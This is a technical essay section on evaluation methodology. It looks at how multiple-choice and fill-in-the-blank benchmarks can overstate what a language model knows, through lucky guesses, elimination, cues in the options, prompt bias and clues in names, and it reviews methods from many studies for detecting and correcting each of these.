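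The positions of the correct answers can greatly affect a model's score. In one experiment, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, scored 67% on questions from MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. Its score fell to 53.3% when the correct answers were moved to the positions it chose least. Under the know-or-guess model, luck accounts for only about 11 points of the original score, so lost lucky guesses may not explain the whole drop of nearly 14 points. Haiku's position preference probably also led it away from some answers it could otherwise find. Moving the correct answers to unpopular positions therefore removes lucky guesses from the score, but may also remove credit for some facts the model knows.

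Jeong and colleagues also found that Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell by half a percentage point when they removed the option labels and by 3 points when they shuffled the options. When they did both, it fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, which is below chance. They take this as evidence that the model had relied on shortcuts. A problem with collecting or matching the unlabeled answers seems more likely, because the model scored 64.6% when the options were shuffled but still labeled.

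In their main experiments, they asked each question five times. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 500 common-sense questions, their method raised the number of consistently correct answers from 337 to 398 and the number of consistently wrong ones from 34 to 59. (These counts come from their results table; the paper's text gives a rise from 96 to 104 for the correct answers.) They kept the options in the same order each time they repeated a question, so a model that favored one position could still choose it all five times.

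Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, changed the options between trials. They made 26 versions of each five-option MedQA question by shuffling the options, replacing a wrong one with "none of the above", or pairing the correct option with a single wrong one. Then they counted how often a model was right on every version:

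| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Right on all 26 versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 73% |
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 18% |
| BioMedical Llama3 8B | 73% | 31% |
| BioMistral 7B | 38% | 11% |

MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 looked almost equally good on the original questions, but the stricter test separated them clearly.

Averaging accuracy over the versions raises the chance baseline from a fifth on the original questions to a third, because some versions have only two or three options. Requiring a model to answer all 26 versions correctly makes the probability of passing by luck negligible, at least if the model guesses independently on each version.

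The stricter test can also reject facts the model has. The know-or-guess formula puts MedLlama3's $K$ at 67.5% on the original questions. If it had the facts for those questions but erred at random on 5% of the versions of each, it would pass all 26 versions on only about 18% of all questions, which matches the result. Random errors alone don't explain the scores, though, because at that rate it would get at least 24 of the 26 versions right on 58% of questions, and Cavalin and colleagues found 34%. Many of MedLlama3's correct answers evidently depended on which options were listed or how they were arranged.

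Cavalin and colleagues treat correct answers to every version of a question as a measure of real knowledge. This is better evidence than a single correct answer, but a model could choose the correct option in every version where it appears simply because it prefers that option's content. They also left the question's wording unchanged, so their test does not show whether the model would still answer correctly if the question were paraphrased.

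### Scoring rules that discourage guessing

Examiners have long tried to discourage students from guessing. With negative marking, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $1/(k-1)$ points, and an abstention earns nothing. A random guess is then worth nothing on average:

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k-1} = 0$$

If a model answers every question, its average score under this rule is $K$. Negative marking by itself therefore gives no more information than the know-or-guess formula, and it does not show which answers were guesses. Any new information about single items comes from the questions the model skips.

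*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares negative marking and five other schemes with ordinary accuracy on 31 models. The prompts explained each rule to the model. The table gives the average score on four options of a model that knows nothing and guesses, for ordinary accuracy and five of the six alternatives:

| Scheme | Rule | Average score for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.25 |
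| Negative marking | 1 if right, −1/3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0 |
| Confidence-based marking | Low confidence: 1 or 0; medium: 2 or −2; high: 3 or −6 | 0.25, −1 or −3.75 |
| Elimination scoring | Share of wrong options eliminated; 0 if the right one is among them | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Elimination with a penalty | 1/3 for each wrong option eliminated, −1 for the right one | 0 |
| Answer until correct | 1 for success on the first try, then 2/3, 1/3 and 0 | 0.5 |

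Under confidence-based marking, a model does best by stating medium confidence when its chance of being right is between two thirds and 80%, and high confidence above that. A correct answer with high confidence should therefore seldom be a guess, if the model's confidence tracks its chance of being right. In the sixth scheme, the model assigns a probability to every option and scores best on average by stating its real probabilities.

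Elimination scoring could reveal partial knowledge, because a model that can rule out only two options can show that. Without a penalty, though, a model that knows nothing can eliminate two of four options at random and average 0.33, more than it would get by picking one answer. With the penalty, random elimination averages zero.

*Check The Scoreboard* uses 1,000 questions each from MMLU, the school science test ARC, and SuperGPQA, a much harder graduate-level test. On ARC, the model ranking by ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking under negative marking, 0.95 with the ranking under confidence-based marking, and 0.93 with the ranking when only the wording of the ordinary prompt changed. The two elimination schemes changed the ranking more, with correlations of 0.80.

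Negative marking changed little because the models seldom abstained on ARC and MMLU, where they also mostly reported high confidence. On SuperGPQA they abstained more often and reported less confidence, so their reports vary somewhat with difficulty. The GPT models still rarely abstained and were the least likely to state low confidence. A researcher therefore can't rely on a model to flag its guesses on easier questions.

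Abstention can also exclude facts the model has from its score. Command R+, an open model from Cohere, abstained more than any other model on all three tests. Its ordinary accuracy of 75.1% on MMLU implies a $K$ of 67%, but its average under negative marking was 62%. Abstaining on pure guesses wouldn't lower the average, so it probably abstained on some questions it could have answered, although the changed prompt may also have affected its answers.

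A scoring scheme can fail because the model does not follow the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.5% of the ARC questions correctly but scored 0.142 under elimination scoring, less than it would have earned by eliminating options at random. It rarely eliminated options, so its eliminations would miss most of its knowledge.

Asking a model for the right answer and, separately, for the wrong ones may be more useful than asking only one of these questions. If the model picks an option as right and then eliminates it as wrong, its first answer is poor evidence of knowledge. *Check The Scoreboard* reports that such contradictions were generally more common in smaller models and in models without extended reasoning. The check needs no access to activations, so a researcher can run it on every item in the key.

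### Guessing rates that differ between questions

The know-or-guess model gives one $K$ for a whole test, but an easy question and a hard one should not get the same estimate. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates a separate probability for each question. Its three-parameter version, which *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) credits to Birnbaum in 1968, gives the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

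$$P_{ij} = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) defines the guessing parameter $c_j$ as the probability of a correct answer even when the question is far too hard. Simpler versions leave out $c_j$. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) points out that they therefore assume the weakest test takers have a success rate close to zero, which is wrong for multiple-choice questions.

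The formula is the know-or-guess model with $c_j$ in place of $1/k$ and $\sigma$ in place of $K$. If we read $\sigma$ as the probability that the model knows the answer, the probability that a correct answer was a guess is $c_j(1-\sigma)/P_{ij}$. For a four-option question with $c_j = 0.25$ and $a_j = 1$, a correct answer has about a 3% chance of being a guess when the model's ability is two units above the question's difficulty, and a 65% chance when it is two units below. A researcher could use these probabilities to weight the items in an answer key, which is not possible with a single $K$ for the whole test.

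Researchers set $c_j$ in different ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) fixes it at one divided by the number of options, on the grounds that language models always give an answer. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) sets it by hand. One of its variants, for a vocabulary test in which people say whether a word is real, uses separate values for real and invented words. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimates a value for each question from the answers of many language models.

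Estimating $c_j$ from the answers avoids the assumption of blind guessing. If the wording of a four-option question gives the answer away so often that even the weakest models are right half the time, the estimate should be near 0.5 instead of 0.25. But the estimate requires answers from many models, including weak ones. It also combines luck with every other way of being right without knowledge, so a high value is a reason to suspect the question but doesn't show how the weak models got it right.

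## Answers reached by elimination or inferred from the options

A model that doesn't represent the answer to a question may still represent enough to rule out some of the options. Suppose a question about Lindgren's birthplace offers Sweden, Norway, Japan and Brazil, and the model represents only that her name sounds Nordic. It can exclude Japan and Brazil and pick at random between the other two, which gives it a 1/2 chance of being right. In general, a model that excludes $j$ wrong options out of $k$ and picks at random from the rest is right with probability $1/(k-j)$.

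The know-or-guess formula assumes a success rate of $1/k$, so it goes badly wrong here. If a model excludes two of the four options on every question, its accuracy is 50%, and the formula gives

$$K = \frac{0.50 - 0.25}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The model appears to know a third of the answers, although it knows none of them. For other numbers of exclusions on four-option questions, a model that knows no answers gets these results:

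| Wrong options excluded | Accuracy | Share the formula counts as known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the model works out "Sweden" rather than guessing it. It uses three other facts (Lindgren was not born in Norway, Japan or Brazil) and the rule that one option must be right, so it would give the same answer if a researcher repeated the question or shuffled the options. Without the list, it might not be able to name the country.

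Most models will know some answers and eliminate options on other questions. Suppose a model knows 400 of 1,000 answers and, on each of the other 600 questions, excludes two of the four options and guesses between the rest. It gets 700 right, 300 of them by guessing, but the formula that corrects for guessing attributes only 100 to luck. Suppose also that an activation reader reports 80% of the facts the model represents and matches the answer key on 5% of the other questions. It matches 335 of the 700 correct answers, an apparent gap of 52%. Correcting for 100 lucky guesses reduces the gap only to 45%, while the true gap is 20%.

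A faithful reader of the Lindgren activations should report the exclusions, such as "not Japan" or "not Brazil", or the impression behind them, such as "a Nordic name". It should not report "Sweden", because nothing in the model favors Sweden over Norway until the model picks one.

Asking about each option separately can reveal this kind of partial knowledge. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) had models judge each option true or false on its own. A model scored one divided by the number of options it accepted, or zero if it rejected the correct one, except that a model that rejected every option got 0.25. They used the score to compare prompts, but a researcher could also apply it to single questions. If the model accepts only Sweden and Norway, it scores 0.5, and its correct answer on the full question is weak evidence that it knew the birthplace.

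### Answering without the question

A model can also get clues about which option is correct from the options. The correct option may be longer or more carefully worded than the others, or the only one of its kind. Researchers look for such cues with a choices-only test, in which they give a model the options without the question. If the options contain no cues, the model should score at chance.

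*Artifacts or Abduction* ran this test on four open models using ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common letter. Llama 2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. People wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answers. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they saw the options one at a time, which suggests that they were comparing options as well as favoring certain phrases.

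A more demanding version trains a model to exploit the cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then scored it on items it had not trained on:

| Test | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
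| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2, on common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options that give MMLU-Pro ten options per question instead of MMLU's four. The trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though more options should leave less room for guessing. Suppose a target model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro. Under the know-or-guess formula, it knows 67% of the answers if the chance rate is 10%, but 49% if the chance rate is really 41%.

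The second figure probably overcorrects, because it assumes that the target model uses the cues as effectively as a model trained to find them. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Using 23% as the chance rate gives a corrected figure of 61%.

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when given it. Researchers can test this with contrast sets, which are pairs of items with the same options but different correct answers. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) gives an example with the options "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that chooses from the options alone will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The paper also cites a study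 that used contrast sets on commonsense questions and found that none of the tested models ranked highly because of shortcuts in the options. A high score from the options alone is a reason to suspect an item, but it does not show how the model answered the full question.

### Shortcuts and reconstructed questions

A model that sees only the answer options, without the question, may still use knowledge of the subject to answer correctly. Given the options solar power, coal, oil and natural gas, it might infer that the question is about renewable energy and choose solar power.

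Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, looked for answers reached by elimination or inferred from the options in reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. They ran 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance when given only the answer choices, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering improved this choices-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test.

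The researchers then classified 180 traces from three models on ARC. Some traces relied on superficial cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, the model recalled facts about the options, ruled out inaccurate options, noticed what several had in common, or guessed the missing question. They also checked whether the guessed questions had the same meaning as the originals. The meanings matched for 83% of correct answers on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% of wrong answers.

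Balepur and colleagues argue that a model that infers the question from the options and then answers it is using the skills the item was supposed to test, and sometimes more. If the model picks solar power this way, it probably represents the fact that solar power is renewable, and an activation reader should be able to find that fact. Another plausible reading of these results is that the options gave away too much, because the item was supposed to test whether the model could get from the question to the answer, and the model succeeded without the question.

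The percentages support the first reading less than they seem to. A model that picks solar power because it is the odd one out, and then makes up a question to fit, will often come up with the original question, while a model that does the same after picking coal almost never will. The percentages would therefore differ greatly between correct and wrong answers even if the guessed question played no part in the choice. The researchers checked that the traces predicted the models' answers and mentioned cues planted among the options, but these checks do not show whether the question or the choice came first. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen the items in training.

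*Artifacts or Abduction* partly addresses whether models infer the question before choosing an answer or invent it afterward. In one experiment, models first wrote a question based on the options and then answered it. They did about as well as on the ordinary choices-only test. The researchers examined 43 of Llama 2's correct answers on ARC, all with an invented question that one of the options could answer. The invented question matched the original in 42% of these cases. Writing the question first makes it less likely that the model invented it to justify its answer, though the model may already have favored an option while writing.

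Reconstructing the question from the options can explain little of a model's choices-only score when the question is about an individual subject. A model given the options Sweden, Norway, Japan and Brazil can infer that the question asks for a country, but not that it is about Lindgren. A high score on such questions more likely comes from a cue in the options, or from some countries being the correct answer unusually often in the test.

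### Finding suspect items

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between shortcuts and reconstructed questions in a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer an item from its options alone and guess the question. A judge model then compares each guess with the original question. The toolkit flags the item if the models, by majority vote, found the correct answer without recovering the question. Of the judges tested against human labels on 271 items, GPT-5 did best, agreeing with the labels 82% of the time. A judge that never found a mismatch would have agreed 64% of the time.

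Accepting reconstructed questions as legitimate reduced the share of suspect items on TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. The toolkit flagged 12% of the MMLU items and 31% of the HellaSwag items. This filter may be too lenient for an answer key, because it clears every item whose question the models recovered, even if they chose the answer first.

The flagged items had surprisingly little effect on overall scores. Across 12 tests, ten models averaged 77% on both the flagged items and the rest, and removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. Results varied by test, however. The models did better on flagged items in SuperGPQA (53% against 47%) but much worse on them in TruthfulQA (60% against 78%).

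A shortcut should make an item easier. The lack of an overall difference may be because strong models already know most of the answers, or because flagged items are harder in other ways. We cannot tell from the average whether a particular correct answer came from a cue. Cues could affect the key of a small target model more, because it knows fewer answers. Dropping the flagged eighth of MMLU seems an easy precaution.

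### Replacing the correct option

Some researchers change the items instead of dropping them. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model can no longer succeed by picking the option it associates with the question. On the English version of MMLU, the models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 66% to 9%.

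The last result is far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that such options are usually wrong. This habit therefore contributes to the fall in accuracy, along with any lack of knowledge, and a researcher who removes every item the model failed from the answer key will also remove some facts the model represents.

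Replacing the correct option with "none of the others" also does not rule out elimination. The model that excludes Japan and Brazil from the Lindgren question must still choose between Norway and "none of the others", and an unbiased guess is right half the time. A model that can exclude all three wrong countries will always pass, even if it does not represent the fact that Lindgren was born in Sweden. Passing this test is evidence that a model did more than match a familiar option to a question, but it is weak evidence that the model represents the missing answer.

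If "none of the others" is correct on every question, a model that always chooses it gets a perfect score. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) avoids this by using "none of the others" to replace the correct option on only $1/k$ of the questions, where $k$ is the number of options, and a wrong option on the rest. A model that always chooses it then scores no better than chance.

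Replacing an option can also leave an item without a clear answer. Many exam questions ask for the best of several options, and the second best may be defensible once the best is removed. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues had a clinician check 100 altered MedQA questions and kept the 68 for which "none of the other answers" was clearly correct. Accuracy on those 68 fell for all six models they tested, even though the models reasoned before answering. It fell from 93% to 84% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a script to remove incompatible MMLU questions, such as those that already had an "all of the above" option. A script like that does not check whether another option is acceptable, so some of the losses they measured may come from faulty items.

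### Rewriting the wrong options

If the options for Lindgren's birthplace are Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland, a model that only recognizes her name as Nordic can't rule any of them out. It is right a quarter of the time, so the correction for chance works again. Close alternatives also make it harder to spot an odd one out. In an example from Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, a question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the correct option to a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

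Good wrong options are hard to produce in large numbers. In the *BenchMarker* study, MMLU-Pro's additional options lowered the average accuracy of ten models from 79% on MMLU to 63%. But the study's toolkit also flagged implausible wrong options in 17% of items, up from 7%, and more than one correct option in 22%, up from 10%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option. A model that represents this fact may choose that option and be marked wrong.

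Attempts to clean up existing tests have had mixed results too. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag with the obviously flawed items removed, and untrained models did worse on its choices-only test. But the model that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 93% on GoldenSwag, against 87% on HellaSwag, so some cues evidently remained. When Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues had GPT-5.2 repair TruthfulQA items, the share with at least two writing errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new error. Raman and colleagues found that harder option sets did not reliably stop models from exploiting the options. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber recommend writing all of an item's options in the same way, which should at least prevent the differences in style found in HellaSwag.

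### Removing the options

Researchers can also drop the options and have the model write its own answer. Grading these answers used to be the main obstacle, because a correct answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues solve this with what they call answer matching, in which a second model compares the answer with a reference answer.

On competition mathematics problems, where a program can check free-form answers, Qwen2.5-7B did much better when it could choose from a list. Its multiple-choice results were a poor guide to which problems it could solve without options. Agreement between the two was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them. Having the model judge each option separately raised agreement to 0.43. Answer matching, which uses a language model to compare the free-form answer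 with a reference answer, reached 0.97, even with a comparison model of only 1.7 billion parameters.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing the answer options lowered accuracy by more than 20% across models. The drop varied enough between models to change their rankings.

Raman and colleagues made similar comparisons with 27 models and 15 tests. They measured how much a model gains from the options beyond what guessing would explain. If $A_{MC}$ is its accuracy with options and $A_{FT}$ its accuracy in free text, the excess is

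$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1-A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the accuracy that the know-or-guess model predicts if free-text accuracy is the share of answers known. If a model scores 70% with four options and 40% without them, knowledge and random guessing account for 55 points, and $E$ is 15 points. If a model knows none of the answers but always excludes two wrong options out of four and guesses between the other two, $E$ is 25 points.

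Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than when they answered in free text. When the models had to reason before seeing the options and then pick one without further reasoning, multiple-choice accuracy remained a good proxy for free-text accuracy. A researcher who needs a multiple-choice answer key can test models this way. The method doesn't work with reasoning models, because they always write a trace before answering and so can reason again once they see the options.

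Raman and colleagues describe $E$ as accuracy that comes from the options rather than from underlying knowledge. This is too strong, because a model may recognize a fact that it cannot produce unaided, much as a person may recognize a name they could not recall. A free-form key would omit such facts, although an activation reader might find them. The key contains fewer answers that the model got right without knowing them, but it may be biased toward the facts that the model represents most clearly.

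It also favors certain kinds of question. Many multiple-choice questions make little sense without their options or have several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues removed these from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which eliminated more than half of the questions and left a set that leaned toward science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether the grader would accept a response that named several answers. A model that has only narrowed the birthplace to two countries might write "Sweden or Norway", and a lenient grader might mark it correct.

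A model can narrow down the answer even when the question lists no options. If Lindgren's name suggests only that she was Nordic, the model has just a few countries to guess from, and it could correctly guess Sweden because Sweden has the largest population.

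## Answers produced by surface heuristics

Surface heuristics use the wording of the prompt, so they work even when a question lists no options.

In the simplest case, the subject's name contains the answer. A model can correctly complete "The Fiat Multipla is produced by" with "Fiat" by copying the word from the prompt. Copying fails for the PlayStation, which Sony makes.

A person's name can also suggest a nationality, as Lindgren's does, or a language. Given "The native language of Jean Marais is", a model can correctly write "French" because Jean is a common French name.

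A model can also answer correctly without using the subject of the question, because some prompts favor one answer regardless of the subject. For example, a model that always answers "red" to "What color is ...?" will sometimes be right. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that models often gave the most common answer when a type of question had few possible answers.

### Removing the helpful names

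*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) examines the first two rules in BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. It reports that BERT gave French as the native language of Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. All four were French-speaking actors.

To measure the effect, they removed guessable questions from LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. Their first filter deleted the 12% of questions whose answer appeared inside the subject's name. The second filter applied to questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. For each part of a person's name, they had BERT complete a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language:". If the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either part, they deleted the question.

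BERT's average accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after the second. Some types of question changed much more. The last column below follows from the accuracies and question counts that Poerner and colleagues published:

| Question about | Share removed | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on those kept | Accuracy on those removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 81% | 86% | 31% | 99% |
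| What something is named after | 75% | 62% | 5% | 80% |
| Native language | 58% | 72% | 46% | 92% |
| Place of birth | 23% | 21% | 10% | 59% |

Most of the original BERT's drop probably came from losing the clues in subjects' names, not from the removed questions being easier for some other reason, such as having more famous subjects. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which a vector learned from Wikipedia replaced the subject's name, so the spelling was not in the input. Its accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% when the same questions were removed.

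A researcher could use the same filters on an answer key for an activation reader, but the filters delete every question a heuristic could answer, even when the model also represents the fact. For example, BERT may have learned Marais's native language from text about him. Filtering would therefore remove some facts the model represents as well as some it doesn't.

### Prompts that favor one answer

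Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) examined the third rule in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*. In LAMA, the five most common answers to each question type cover 48% of the questions on average. They built a second set with the same 41 question types, in which every answer to a given type appeared equally often, so the top five covered only 8%.

BERT's five most common predictions covered 58% of the questions in LAMA and still covered 52% in the new set, where the correct answers are evenly spread. A model that relied on facts about the subjects should have spread its predictions out too. BERT's accuracy fell from 30% to 16%, but part of that fall may be because a set with evenly spread answers probably includes more obscure places and things, which BERT may have known less about. The concentration of its predictions is therefore better evidence of a bias toward certain answers than the fall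 in accuracy.

Cao and colleagues hid the subject, so that BERT had to complete a sentence like "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the question types, the correlation between BERT's answer distributions with and without the subject was above 0.6. They describe BERT's method as guided guessing, in which the prompt supplies a set of likely answers and the subject shifts the choice somewhat.

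A prompt can also score well because it biases the model toward answers that are common in the test. For example, on questions about where people worked, the model got 11% right with "used to work in" and 40% with "was born in", even though the second prompt is about the wrong fact. Choosing the prompt on a separate set of questions doesn't prevent this, because a biased prompt will do well on any set with the same common answers.

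### Newer models

Newer models store far more facts than BERT and need these rules less often for famous subjects, but the clues are still informative. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini only a person's name and a list of 99 nationalities, and the model chose correctly 76% of the time. The model may have recognized some of the names, which belonged to real people. However, a simple classifier that used only short letter sequences still got 48% on names it had not trained on, while random guessing would get 1%.

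Whether a model acts on such a clue depends on what the prompt asks for. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short texts about a person and asked for the person's occupation, age, country and gender. The models were allowed to answer that a detail was not given. When a text omitted these details and used an invented name, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna never supplied a country, occupation or age. They sometimes inferred gender, Claude for 17% of the invented names and Gemini for about 10%.

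These models can evidently refrain from guessing a country from a name. But the prompt told them to use only the text and allowed them to abstain, while a model asked a typical factual question is expected to answer. When Wang and Song added just a warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed, GPT-5.6 Luna declined to state a gender in 50% of cases across all names, down from 68%.

Small open models seem more prone to shortcuts. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compared models' answers to questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" with the lengths those models gave for each river. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a simple formula predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. It used only the popularity of the two subjects, their order in the prompt, and how closely they were associated with the words of the question.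 Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their numbers more when those numbers were reliable. So a small model may have a fact and still answer from a cue. The behavioral label is then correct, even though the answer did not come from the fact.

These experiments don't show what share of a target model's correct answers come from cues. A researcher has to measure that for each model and set of questions.

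### Invented subjects

Questions about invented people can show how often a model bases its answer on a name. For example, a researcher can combine common Swedish first names and surnames, check that no well-known person has the resulting name, and ask the model where each invented person was born. If the model answers "Sweden" for 90% of them, it is basing those answers on the name.

That figure is not yet the rate $c$ at which the model is right without the fact, because an invented person has no true birthplace. Let $a$ be how often the model follows the cue and $v$ how often the cue points to the correct answer for real people. If the two are independent, and the model is otherwise never right by luck,

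$$c \approx a \cdot v$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.9 and $v$ is 0.48, the accuracy of Inoshita's letter-based classifier. Then $c$ is about 0.43. If the model represents the fact for half the people in the test, about 30% of its correct answers come from names. A researcher who assumed blind guessing among 99 countries would estimate that share at 1%.

Invented names need to be chosen carefully. Wang and Song's models claimed to recognize between 5% and 20% of them, despite an instruction not to guess. Some invented names also contain clues that their makers may not have intended. *HalluLens* (2025), a test of how often models make things up, creates imaginary species by mixing the names of real ones. A model asked where one of these species, "Penapis lusitanica", lives could answer "Portugal" because of the Latin word "lusitanica".

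Names without these clues provide a baseline. *MemoReason* (2026) uses invented names that avoid both ordinary first names, surnames and place names and slight edits of them. If a model answers "Sweden" for 90% of Swedish-sounding names and 5% of names like these, the sound of the name accounts for the 85-point difference and the prompt accounts for the 5%.

### Subjects that contradict the cue

For real people, researchers can look for cases where the cue suggests the wrong answer. A model that correctly gives French as Daniel Ceccaldi's native language cannot have inferred it from his Italian-sounding surname. Karvonen and colleagues apply the same idea to the invented people in their tests by shuffling their attributes so that names no longer predict those attributes.

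A correct answer here rules out only the cue the researcher had in mind. If the prompt favors "French" for everyone, the model will also be right about Ceccaldi. And a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing, since a strong cue may override it. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), the prompt stated that a man named Li Wei lived in Russia, but Mistral-7B still answered according to the cultural origin of his name.

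### Prompts without a subject

Researchers replace the subject of a prompt with something meaningless to find which answers the rest of the prompt makes likely. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) uses a mask token, "N/A" or nothing. If the model still gives one answer a higher probability than the others, that answer is weak evidence of knowledge even when it is correct for the real subject.

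*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) turns the strength of the preference into a number,

$$\text{bias} = 1 - \frac{H}{H_{\max}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the candidate answers, a measure of how spread out they are, and $H_{\max}$ is the entropy when all candidates are equally likely. The bias is 0 for an even spread and 1 if all the probability falls on one answer. Single templates can be far more biased than their average. For one type of question, the probability of "science" averaged 8% over all templates but reached 53% for "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements".

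Replacing the subject with "N/A" doesn't reveal the effect of names, because it removes them. It can also mislead if the model treats "N/A" differently from an unfamiliar real name. Comparing the results with those for invented names that carry no clues would help detect this.

### Popularity as a stand-in for knowledge

Many researchers keep only questions about well-known subjects rather than test for cues, reasoning that a model is more likely to have learned a fact that its training text repeats often. Counting mentions in that text takes a lot of computation, and outsiders can't do it when the developer hasn't released the text, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* used monthly Wikipedia page views instead.

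Page views track exposure fairly well. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often subjects appeared in training text and found a strong correlation with their popularity on Wikipedia. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that 22 models gave to each subject's name. The correlation averaged 0.70 but ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so the same threshold can mean different things for different models.

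Surface cues weaken the link between a subject's popularity and a model's accuracy. *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested models on 14,000 questions of 16 types and found that they were usually more accurate about more popular subjects. But on questions asking which country something is in, accuracy was high and did not rise with popularity, probably because the names revealed the answer even for obscure subjects. If a model does as well on obscure subjects as on famous ones, it may be relying heavily on cues.

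A model can also associate a popular subject with the wrong answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted the answers of Llama 3 8B by the subject's popularity. From the least to the most popular group, correct answers rose from 5% to 52%. Errors that depended on a strong association with the subject, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, rose from 1% to 14%. The same kind of association will sometimes produce a correct answer, so a correct answer about a popular subject doesn't guarantee that the model has linked it to the right relation.

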